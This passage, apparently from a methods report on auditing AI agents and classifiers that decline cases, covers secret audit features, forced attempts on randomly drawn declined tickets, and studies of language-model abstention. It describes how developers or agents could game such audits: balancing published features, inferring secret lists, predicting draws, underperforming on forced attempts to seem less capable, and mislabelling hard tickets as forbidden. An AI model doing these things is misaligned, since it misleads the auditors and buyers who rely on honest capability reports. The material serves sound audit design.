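Secrecy can also make decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the error rate when people must guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. They simulated applicants' responses using data on 20,222 loans from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. The lender used a strict rule because it expected applicants to improve their features, so creditworthy applicants had to improve theirs too. Many guessed the rule wrongly and failed to meet it. When applicants had little information, secrecy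 led the lender to reject about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted under a published rule.

This result differs from the employer's coin toss partly because the two rest on different assumptions. Ederer and colleagues assume that the employer can predict how the worker will respond to uncertainty, while the lender in the simulation designs its rule as if applicants knew it. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to anticipate applicants' guesses could again learn a nearly optimal rule. Their "price of opacity" can even be negative, meaning that secrecy can reduce the lender's errors.

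A case-mix audit should have less of this problem, because an agent that chooses tickets at random will pass, apart from false alarms, without knowing which features matter. Secrecy can still hurt agents that decline tickets for good reasons. If an owner has forbidden an agent to touch payment code, and payment code is a secret feature, the agent may fail the audit. An owner who knew the secret features could have reported those tickets separately. An owner who doesn't know them might instead make the agent attempt tickets that it should decline.

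### Cues outside the pool

Keeping audit features secret does not help the auditor find a cue that nobody can code as a feature, such as whatever lets image models detect race in X-rays. To catch selection on such cues, the auditor would have to randomize which cases the system attempts instead of which features to check.

An auditor can detect selection on a hidden cue by using a feature that is only loosely related to it. Suppose nobody has coded whether tickets include a log, but the auditor has secretly coded whether a programmer reported the bug, and this matches the presence of a log on 60% of tickets of each length. Programmers will have reported 57% of the attempted tickets and 40% of the declined ones. This 17-point gap is more than five standard errors, so even the strict test would almost always flag it.

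If the developer knows that this feature is in the pool, it can hide the selection. The agent still attempts all 500 tickets with logs, but makes its other 100 attempts only on tickets that programmers did not report. It then attempts 60% of the tickets from each kind of reporter, and its selection gain is still 15 points. A random draw from a published pool can therefore encourage a developer to balance every feature in the pool, but it gives the developer no reason to stop selecting on features outside the pool. An auditor could publish part of the pool and keep some of these loosely related features secret.

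### Leaks and the right to know the rules

A developer can learn about a secret list from audit results, even if nobody discloses it. Suppose the list has ten of the 40 features and a developer submits a version that selects strongly on only one of the 40. It has a 75% chance of passing. If it passes, the developer can infer that the feature is not on the list and keep using it through every later audit. If the ten features are instead drawn at random for each audit, a pass gives no information about the next draw, and the same version would have only a 42% chance of passing another three audits.

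Outsiders may also combine what they learn. Ghalme and colleagues describe a public effort in Germany to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score, from data that volunteers donated. Developers could do something similar by comparing their audit results.

An auditor could cover more of the pool by never drawing the same feature twice. Three audits would then test 30 of the 40 features and would draw at least one of three unbalanced features almost 99% of the time, up from 93%. But if the auditor named the features after each audit, the developer would know which ten were left for the fourth.

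The audited company also has a reasonable claim to know the rules, especially if it could lose a contract by failing. The auditor can meet part of this claim by publishing the statistical test, the threshold for failing and the appeal procedure. Before the trial, the auditor can also give a sealed copy of the secret list to a third party, so the company can later confirm that nobody chose the features after seeing the results. But a company that fails needs to know which features were unbalanced to defend itself, since it may have had a good reason to decline tickets with those features. Once the auditor has named them, other developers may hear of them, so the auditor should treat them as published and find new ones before the next audit.

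## Forcing attempts on a random sample of declined cases

An auditor who makes the system attempt a random sample of the cases it declined doesn't need to know what cue it selects on, whereas an auditor who draws features at random can miss a cue that nobody has coded. In the ticket trial, most of the attempted tickets have a log and none of the declined ones do. But a random sample of the declined tickets differs from the other declined tickets only by chance, in every feature the agent could have read.

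Let D be 1 if the auditor draws a declined case and 0 if not, and let f be the fraction drawn. A lottery gives every declined case the same chance whatever its full input, Z, so among declined cases

P(D = 1 | Z) = f, and therefore Cov(s, D) = 0.

A selection gain comes from a positive covariance of this kind, so the forced attempts have no selection gain, apart from chance. The lottery also removes the conflict between the missing-at-random and overlap assumptions, because every declined case now has a known, nonzero chance of being attempted that does not depend on its difficulty.

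### Running the audit

1. The agent decides whether to attempt each ticket, and the auditor logs the decision before drawing anything.
2. The auditor draws a known fraction of the declined tickets. With f = 1/4, this is 100 of the 400.
3. The agent must attempt the drawn tickets, with the same tools and computing budget per ticket as usual.
4. Someone scores the results by the same standard as the other repairs, ideally without knowing which attempts were forced.
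5. The auditor combines the two groups:

estimated full-set success rate = p × (attempted success rate) + (1 − p) × (forced success rate).

Half of the declined tickets are short and half are long. The agent has a 65% chance of fixing a short one and a 25% chance of fixing a long one, so the 100 forced attempts should produce about 45 fixes. With 45 fixes, the estimate is 0.6 × 82.5% + 0.4 × 45% = 67.5%, which is the true rate.

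A rate of 45% from 100 attempts has a standard error of 5 points. Since declined tickets are only 40% of the total, this adds 2 points to the standard error of the full-set estimate, for a 95% margin of roughly 4 points. The resulting interval is about 8 points wide, compared with 40 points for the worst-case interval from the same trial. Applying the estimate to future tickets widens the margin to about 4.5 points, because the 1,000 tickets are themselves a sample. The upper end is then 72%, below the 75% requirement, so the buyer can reject the agent.

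For the tickets in the trial, 50 forced attempts would give a margin of error of about 5.5 points, still small enough to reject the agent, while 25 would give nearly 8. The margin is proportional to the share of cases declined, so a system that seldom declines needs fewer forced attempts for the same margin. A buyer who already uses the agent could spread the work out by forcing an attempt on one in every 20 declined tickets. If the agent declined tickets at the same rate as in the trial, that would produce 100 forced attempts for every 5,000 tickets received.

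### Scoring that removes the reward for selection

Scoring each ticket gives the same estimate. A successful repair scores 1 if the agent chose the ticket and 1/f if the auditor forced it. Every other ticket scores 0, including declined tickets the auditor did not draw. With f = 1/4, the expected total is 495 + 4 × 45 = 675 out of 1,000.

If a ticket's chance of success is s, its expected score is

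- s, if the agent attempts it;
- f × s × (1/f) = s, if the agent declines it.

A short ticket without a log therefore adds 0.65 to the expected score whether the agent attempts or declines it. The agent could raise its attempted success rate by declining such tickets, but declining can't raise this score, because the expected score per ticket always equals the full-set success rate.

The fraction forced can vary between tickets. An auditor could force attempts on 40% of the declined long tickets and 10% of the declined short ones, then count each success on a forced long ticket 2.5 times and each success on a forced short ticket 10 times. This works as long as the auditor knows every declined ticket's chance of being forced and none of those chances is zero.

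The agent must not be able to predict the draw. If it knew that the auditor would force every fourth ticket it declined, it could arrange for the forced tickets to be easy ones. Each forced ticket stands for four declined tickets, so a short ticket with a log would count as an expected 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 successes instead of 0.95.

A weak agent could also benefit from noise. Suppose the auditor forced attempts on only ten of the 400 declined tickets and counted each success 40 times. The agent would then have about a one in ten chance of scoring above 75%, despite its true rate of 67.5%. Declining more tickets would make the score noisier. The buyer can remove this advantage by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval, rather than the estimate, to exceed 75%.

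This score neither penalizes nor rewards useful caution, but the forced attempts can be used to judge that caution separately. They imply that by declining 400 tickets, the agent gave up about 180 fixes and avoided about 220 failed repairs. If reviewing a failed repair costs more than about 82% of what a fix is worth, the agent was right to decline those tickets, even though 82.5% overstates its capability.

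### When the system itself declines at random

Choe and colleagues worked out the theory for classifiers that decline some inputs. Their "counterfactual score" is a classifier's expected score if it could not decline. When each answer is scored as a success or failure, this is the success rate on the full set. In one of their examples, several companies offer image classifiers in a free version that declines some pictures and a paid version that answers them all. A customer wants to know which paid version is best but can see only the free versions' answers.

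Scores on independent test data are already missing at random given the full input, so the evaluator needs only overlap, which means that the classifier attempts every kind of input with a probability of at least some ε above zero. The classifier can meet this condition by declining partly at random.

The evaluator then estimates two quantities for each case. One is e(Z), the chance that the classifier attempts it, and the other is m(Z), the score predicted from similar attempted cases. The estimate is the average over all cases of

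m(Z) + [A/e(Z)] × (S − m(Z)),

where S is the actual score and A is 1 for an attempt and 0 otherwise. The first term is a prediction. The second corrects it using the observed results, giving more weight to attempts that were unlikely to happen. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right if either e or m is right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, so it can be much smaller than either.

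Forced attempts can correct the estimate from the earlier difficulty predictor, whose marks were 80% correct. Its predictions for the declined tickets, combined with the 495 observed fixes, gave a full-set rate of 73.3%. It would predict about 59 fixes in the 100 forced attempts, but the agent makes only 45. The auditor therefore lowers the predicted rate for all declined tickets by 14 points, which reduces the full-set estimate to 67.5%. This adjustment corrects for a poor predictor's bias, and a good predictor would narrow the margin of error.

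Choe and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data where they knew the answer. They placed 2,000 points at random in a square, labelled them by which side of a diagonal line they fell on, and reversed 15% of the labels. One classifier used the correct line and the other a curve. Each declined 80% of the points near its own boundary and 20% of those elsewhere. Over all points, the first classifier was right 86% of the time and the second 74%. On the points they attempted, the rates were 86% and 81%, so selection reduced the apparent difference from 12 percentage points to 5.

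They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true difference. A valid interval should miss about 5% of the time.

| Method | Linear models | Random forest | Several learners combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 100% | 64% | 91% |
| Inverse-probability weights only | 76% | 14% | 3% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 5% | 5% |

With the two flexible kinds of model, the doubly robust intervals had the right error rate and were about half as wide as those from weights alone. With linear models, the intervals never contained the true value, because linear models couldn't describe where the classifiers declined or how well they did on the points they attempted. An auditor who runs the lottery knows the attempt probability, which is 1 for tickets the agent chose and f for those it declined, so the result is unbiased even if the prediction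 model is bad.

In another simulation, the intervals became unreliable when ε fell below 0.2. That threshold is specific to this example, but the simulation shows the risk of relying on a few heavily weighted results.

Choe and colleagues then compared image classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes:

- Two versions of one classifier that declined at random, with probabilities between 20% and 80%, had a true difference of zero. The interval ran from −0.014 to 0.008.
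- Two different classifiers had a measured difference of −0.029 when they answered everything. The interval, −0.051 to −0.028, only just contained it.
- For the two versions that differed only in their confidence threshold, the interval ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which again contained the true difference of zero.

Choe and colleagues explain that the apparent success without randomness in the last result was partly luck, because both versions happened to score about equally well on the pictures they declined.

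They also give a version of their intervals that remains valid however often the evaluator looks at the results. A buyer who forces a few tickets each week should use this version, because checking an ordinary interval every week increases the chance of a false result. The intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones.

### Requiring randomness by policy

A vendor has little reason to let its system attempt a random sample of the cases it declines, so Choe and colleagues argue that regulators may have to require it. They cite a 2022 investigation of Tesla's Autopilot by the American road-safety regulator. By their account, the investigation found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash. Such handovers improve the system's safety figures if those figures count only the time when it is in control.

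Choe and colleagues propose that vendors give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its answer on at least a fraction ε of the cases it would decline. The parties would agree on ε, and the vendor could keep the model private. The underlying model's answers alone are not enough, they say, because evaluators also need to know how it performs on the cases the deployed system actually declines. The auditor of the coding agent logs each decision first for the same reason.

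In a forced-attempt audit, the system can follow any fixed rule for declining cases, and chance only decides which declined cases receive an extra attempt. The audit therefore avoids an objection raised in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024), that random abstention is impractical for systems that hand difficult cases to people. That objection applies to systems that make their real decisions at random. A hospital, for example, would not want chance to decide whether a doctor or an algorithm reads a scan.

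### Forced and chosen answers in six language models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared forced and chosen answers directly. They gave six language models nine sets of hard questions on subjects including obscure facts, exam mathematics and moral judgements. Each model first had to answer every question, then saw the questions again with the option to abstain.

| Model | Right when forced to answer all | Right on questions it chose | Gain |
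|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 6.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen 3 30B | 27.7% | 29.0% | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 0.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 0.1 points |

These totals partly reflect models avoiding whole subjects. An auditor who recorded the subject could correct for that, so the results within single subjects are more revealing. On the factual questions, GPT-5.2 mini declined 53%. It was right on 22.3% when forced to answer them all and on 43.6% of those it chose to answer, a selection gain of 21 points. The formula for the selection gain implies that it would have been right on only about 4% of the questions it declined. Claude's figures were almost the same. An auditor who had recorded only the subject would have missed this whole gain, which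 is about four times GPT-4o's gain in the earlier multiple-choice experiment.

Results in other subjects were very different. When Claude had to rate its confidence before deciding, it declined 36% of the mathematics questions but was right on only 2.2% of the rest, compared with 4.1% of the full set. It apparently declined some questions it could have answered, though it got so few right that the difference may be due to chance. Gemini declined under 1% of both the factual and the mathematics questions. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a selection gain measured on one subject or model applies to another.

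Claude's overall gain also depended on the prompt, rising from 4 to 13 points when Claude first had to rate its confidence, effort and ability. Forced attempts are therefore good evidence only about the system and instructions that produced them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues seem to have used the forced answers to score the questions that models chose to answer, since the two accuracy figures are identical wherever a model declined nothing. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of selection, and the study can't show whether having to answer changes how well a model performs.

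For short questions, an auditor can force every case instead of a sample, because each answer takes little compute. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) did this with five models on factual questions. GPT-5.5 was right on 59.0% of the questions when it answered all of them. With one of the study's filters, which made the model question itself first, 88% of the questions got through, and the model was right on 66.2% of those. The filter may have changed some answers as well as removing some questions, so selection may not account for all of the 7-point difference.

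### Whether a forced attempt is a fair test

An agent that recognizes a forced attempt might put less work into it, though nobody appears to have measured whether current systems do this. If the agent gave up early and fixed 30% of the forced tickets instead of 45%, the estimate would fall to 61.5%. A developer who wants a high score has good reason to prevent this, but one who wants the system to look less capable, for example to avoid stricter rules, has an incentive to allow it. A developer could also raise the estimate by giving forced attempts a larger computing budget, so the auditor should set the budget in advance.

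The auditor can make forced attempts harder to recognize by mixing the drawn tickets with a random sample of tickets the agent had chosen, and running the whole batch under instructions that don't offer the option to decline. The chosen tickets serve as a control. The agent fixed 82.5% of such tickets the first time, so a rate of 65% on the control tickets would suggest that the new instructions lower its performance. With 100 control tickets, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so the auditor would detect a large drop but could easily miss a small one.

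This control can mislead the auditor if the agent works normally on tickets that look promising but gives up early on those it would have declined. The auditor can look for this by comparing how many steps the agent took on each attempt and how it ended them. But a short attempt doesn't prove low effort, because an agent that can't reproduce a bug may have little left to try.

### Shadow attempts

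Acting on a forced attempt can be dangerous. If a system declines a scan because it cannot read it reliably, nobody should treat the patient based on a forced reading. A shadow attempt avoids this harm because the auditor scores the system's work but nobody uses it. For example, a doctor still reads the scan and decides the treatment based on that reading. Similarly, a coding agent edits a copy of the repository that nobody will merge.

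When a model's answers are available for the cases it handed to people, an evaluator can compare the model and the people on the same cases. Palomba and colleagues did this in an experiment on detecting hate speech. The people were only about 2 points more accurate than the model over all cases, but nearly 30 points more accurate on the 10% that the system was most likely to hand over. On a set of galaxy images, the researchers found no clear benefit from handing over the same share of cases. An evaluator could not have learned either result from the system's accuracy on the cases it kept.

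A shadow attempt can be very simple. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a model can either answer a four-option question or consult an expert for a score penalty. The researchers count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its own answer, even when it chose the expert. This makes it easy to score every declined question, but it may underrate a model that would have reasoned at length before answering.

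In a shadow attempt, an agent should do the work rather than describe it. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, found signs that models can be more cautious when they only state a decision than when they act with tools. Asking the coding agent whether and how it would fix a ticket might therefore mislead an auditor. It is safer to let the agent edit the copy and run the tests.

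Some cases cannot be copied. If an agent's task is to settle a complaint with a customer, the outcome depends on how the customer responds to the agent's messages. Using a simulated customer would make the attempt harmless but would change the task. Palomba and colleagues note that running a model on extra cases can be expensive or expose sensitive data, and that an owner may be reluctant to share unused answers with an outside auditor. If these problems affect only some of the cases, the auditor can sample from the rest and assume the success rate on the excluded cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

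### Attempts nobody can grade and refusals for other reasons

Some forced attempts will produce no clear result. Suppose the graders can't decide whether ten of the 100 forced repairs work, and 40 of the other 90 do. The success rate on the declined tickets is then between 40% and 50%, and the full-set rate is between 65.5% and 69.5%, before sampling error. Dropping the ten would give a single figure, but would assume that they succeeded as often as the others. The auditor should also treat any ticket that the agent still refuses as an unclear result.

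Other cases have no right answer, so a forced attempt at them must fail. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and found that models often picked a remaining wrong option, even on questions they had consistently answered correctly before. High accuracy on answerable questions did not guarantee that a model would decline unanswerable ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that the system declined the cases with no right answer and attempted the rest. Someone who doesn't know what the system decided has to check whether the sampled declined cases, and a sample of the attempted ones, have right answers.

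*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on 194 science questions, each asked once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. Declining is a mistake in the first version and the only correct response in the second, so the design separates wrongly declining from failing to decline. If many of a buyer's cases have no valid answer, the auditor should report the success rate on answerable cases separately. Otherwise a system that rightly declined the unanswerable ones would look worse than it is.

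A system may also decline cases it could have handled. In the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Gemini declined 58% of the moral questions but would have been right on about 60% of those, slightly more than on the ones it answered. DeepSeek declined about half of the questions and would have been right on half of the ones it declined. The percentages imply there were only 43 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both models were declining for some reason other than expecting to fail. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) likewise distinguishes questions a model should decline because it lacks the knowledge from those that are subjective or leave out necessary details.

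A model's decision to hand a question to a tool can change even when the question gets no harder. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence of doubt into models' reasoning before they made this decision. The share of questions that Qwen3-14B handed over rose from 7.5% to 35.8%, while a neutral sentence left it at 6.6%.

None of this biases the forced-attempt estimate, because the lottery covers declined cases whatever the reason for declining them. The reason does matter if the buyer never wanted some of those cases attempted. Suppose again that the owner has forbidden the agent to touch payment code, and that 100 of the 400 declined tickets concern payments. The auditor can leave these out and draw from the other 300. If the agent would fix 45% of those, its success rate on the 900 permitted tickets is 70%. The auditor should identify the forbidden tickets from the owner's written rule and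 the files involved, not from the agent's stated reason, because the agent could otherwise remove hard tickets from the draw by calling them forbidden.

### How declined cases fared with people or other systems

If the system can't make forced attempts, the auditor may still be able to find out what happened to the declined cases. Programmers will have resolved many of the tickets, and doctors will have read the scans. This information is often free, but it shows how hard the cases were for those people rather than for the system.

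Suppose programmers fix 90% of the tickets the agent declined and 90% of a comparable sample of those it attempted. They can work without a log because they can ask the person who reported the bug. Their results would suggest that the declined tickets were no harder, yet the agent would fix only 45% of them, compared with 82.5% of those it chose. Results from another agent would have the same weakness if that agent didn't rely on logs.

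If people do much worse on the declined cases than on the accepted ones, the declined cases are probably harder in general, which is some evidence that the system avoided difficult work. Similar results on both groups are less informative, because they show only that the system did not avoid cases that are hard for people.

Palomba and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect of handing over borderline cases when only human results exist for the declined cases. Many systems give each case a score and hand it over to a person if the score passes a cut-off. Cases just below the cut-off should be nearly identical to those just above it, so the evaluator can compare the model's accuracy just below with people's accuracy just above and treat the difference as the effect. The evaluator needs the ranking behind the system's decisions and must assume that neither the model's accuracy nor people's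 accuracy jumps at the cut-off.

The estimate applies only to borderline cases. It can't show how the system would do on the declined cases furthest from the cut-off, where it may fail most often. The estimate also needs plenty of data near the cut-off. On the four real datasets that Palomba and colleagues tried, many of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero.

Human repairs are more useful to the auditor for grading shadow attempts. Once a programmer has fixed a declined ticket, the auditor can turn the fix into tests, restore the repository to its state before the fix and run the agent on it. The agent must not have access to the programmer's fix, and the auditor should still choose tickets at random from all those declined. Leaving out the tickets that programmers failed to fix could again make the estimate too high.
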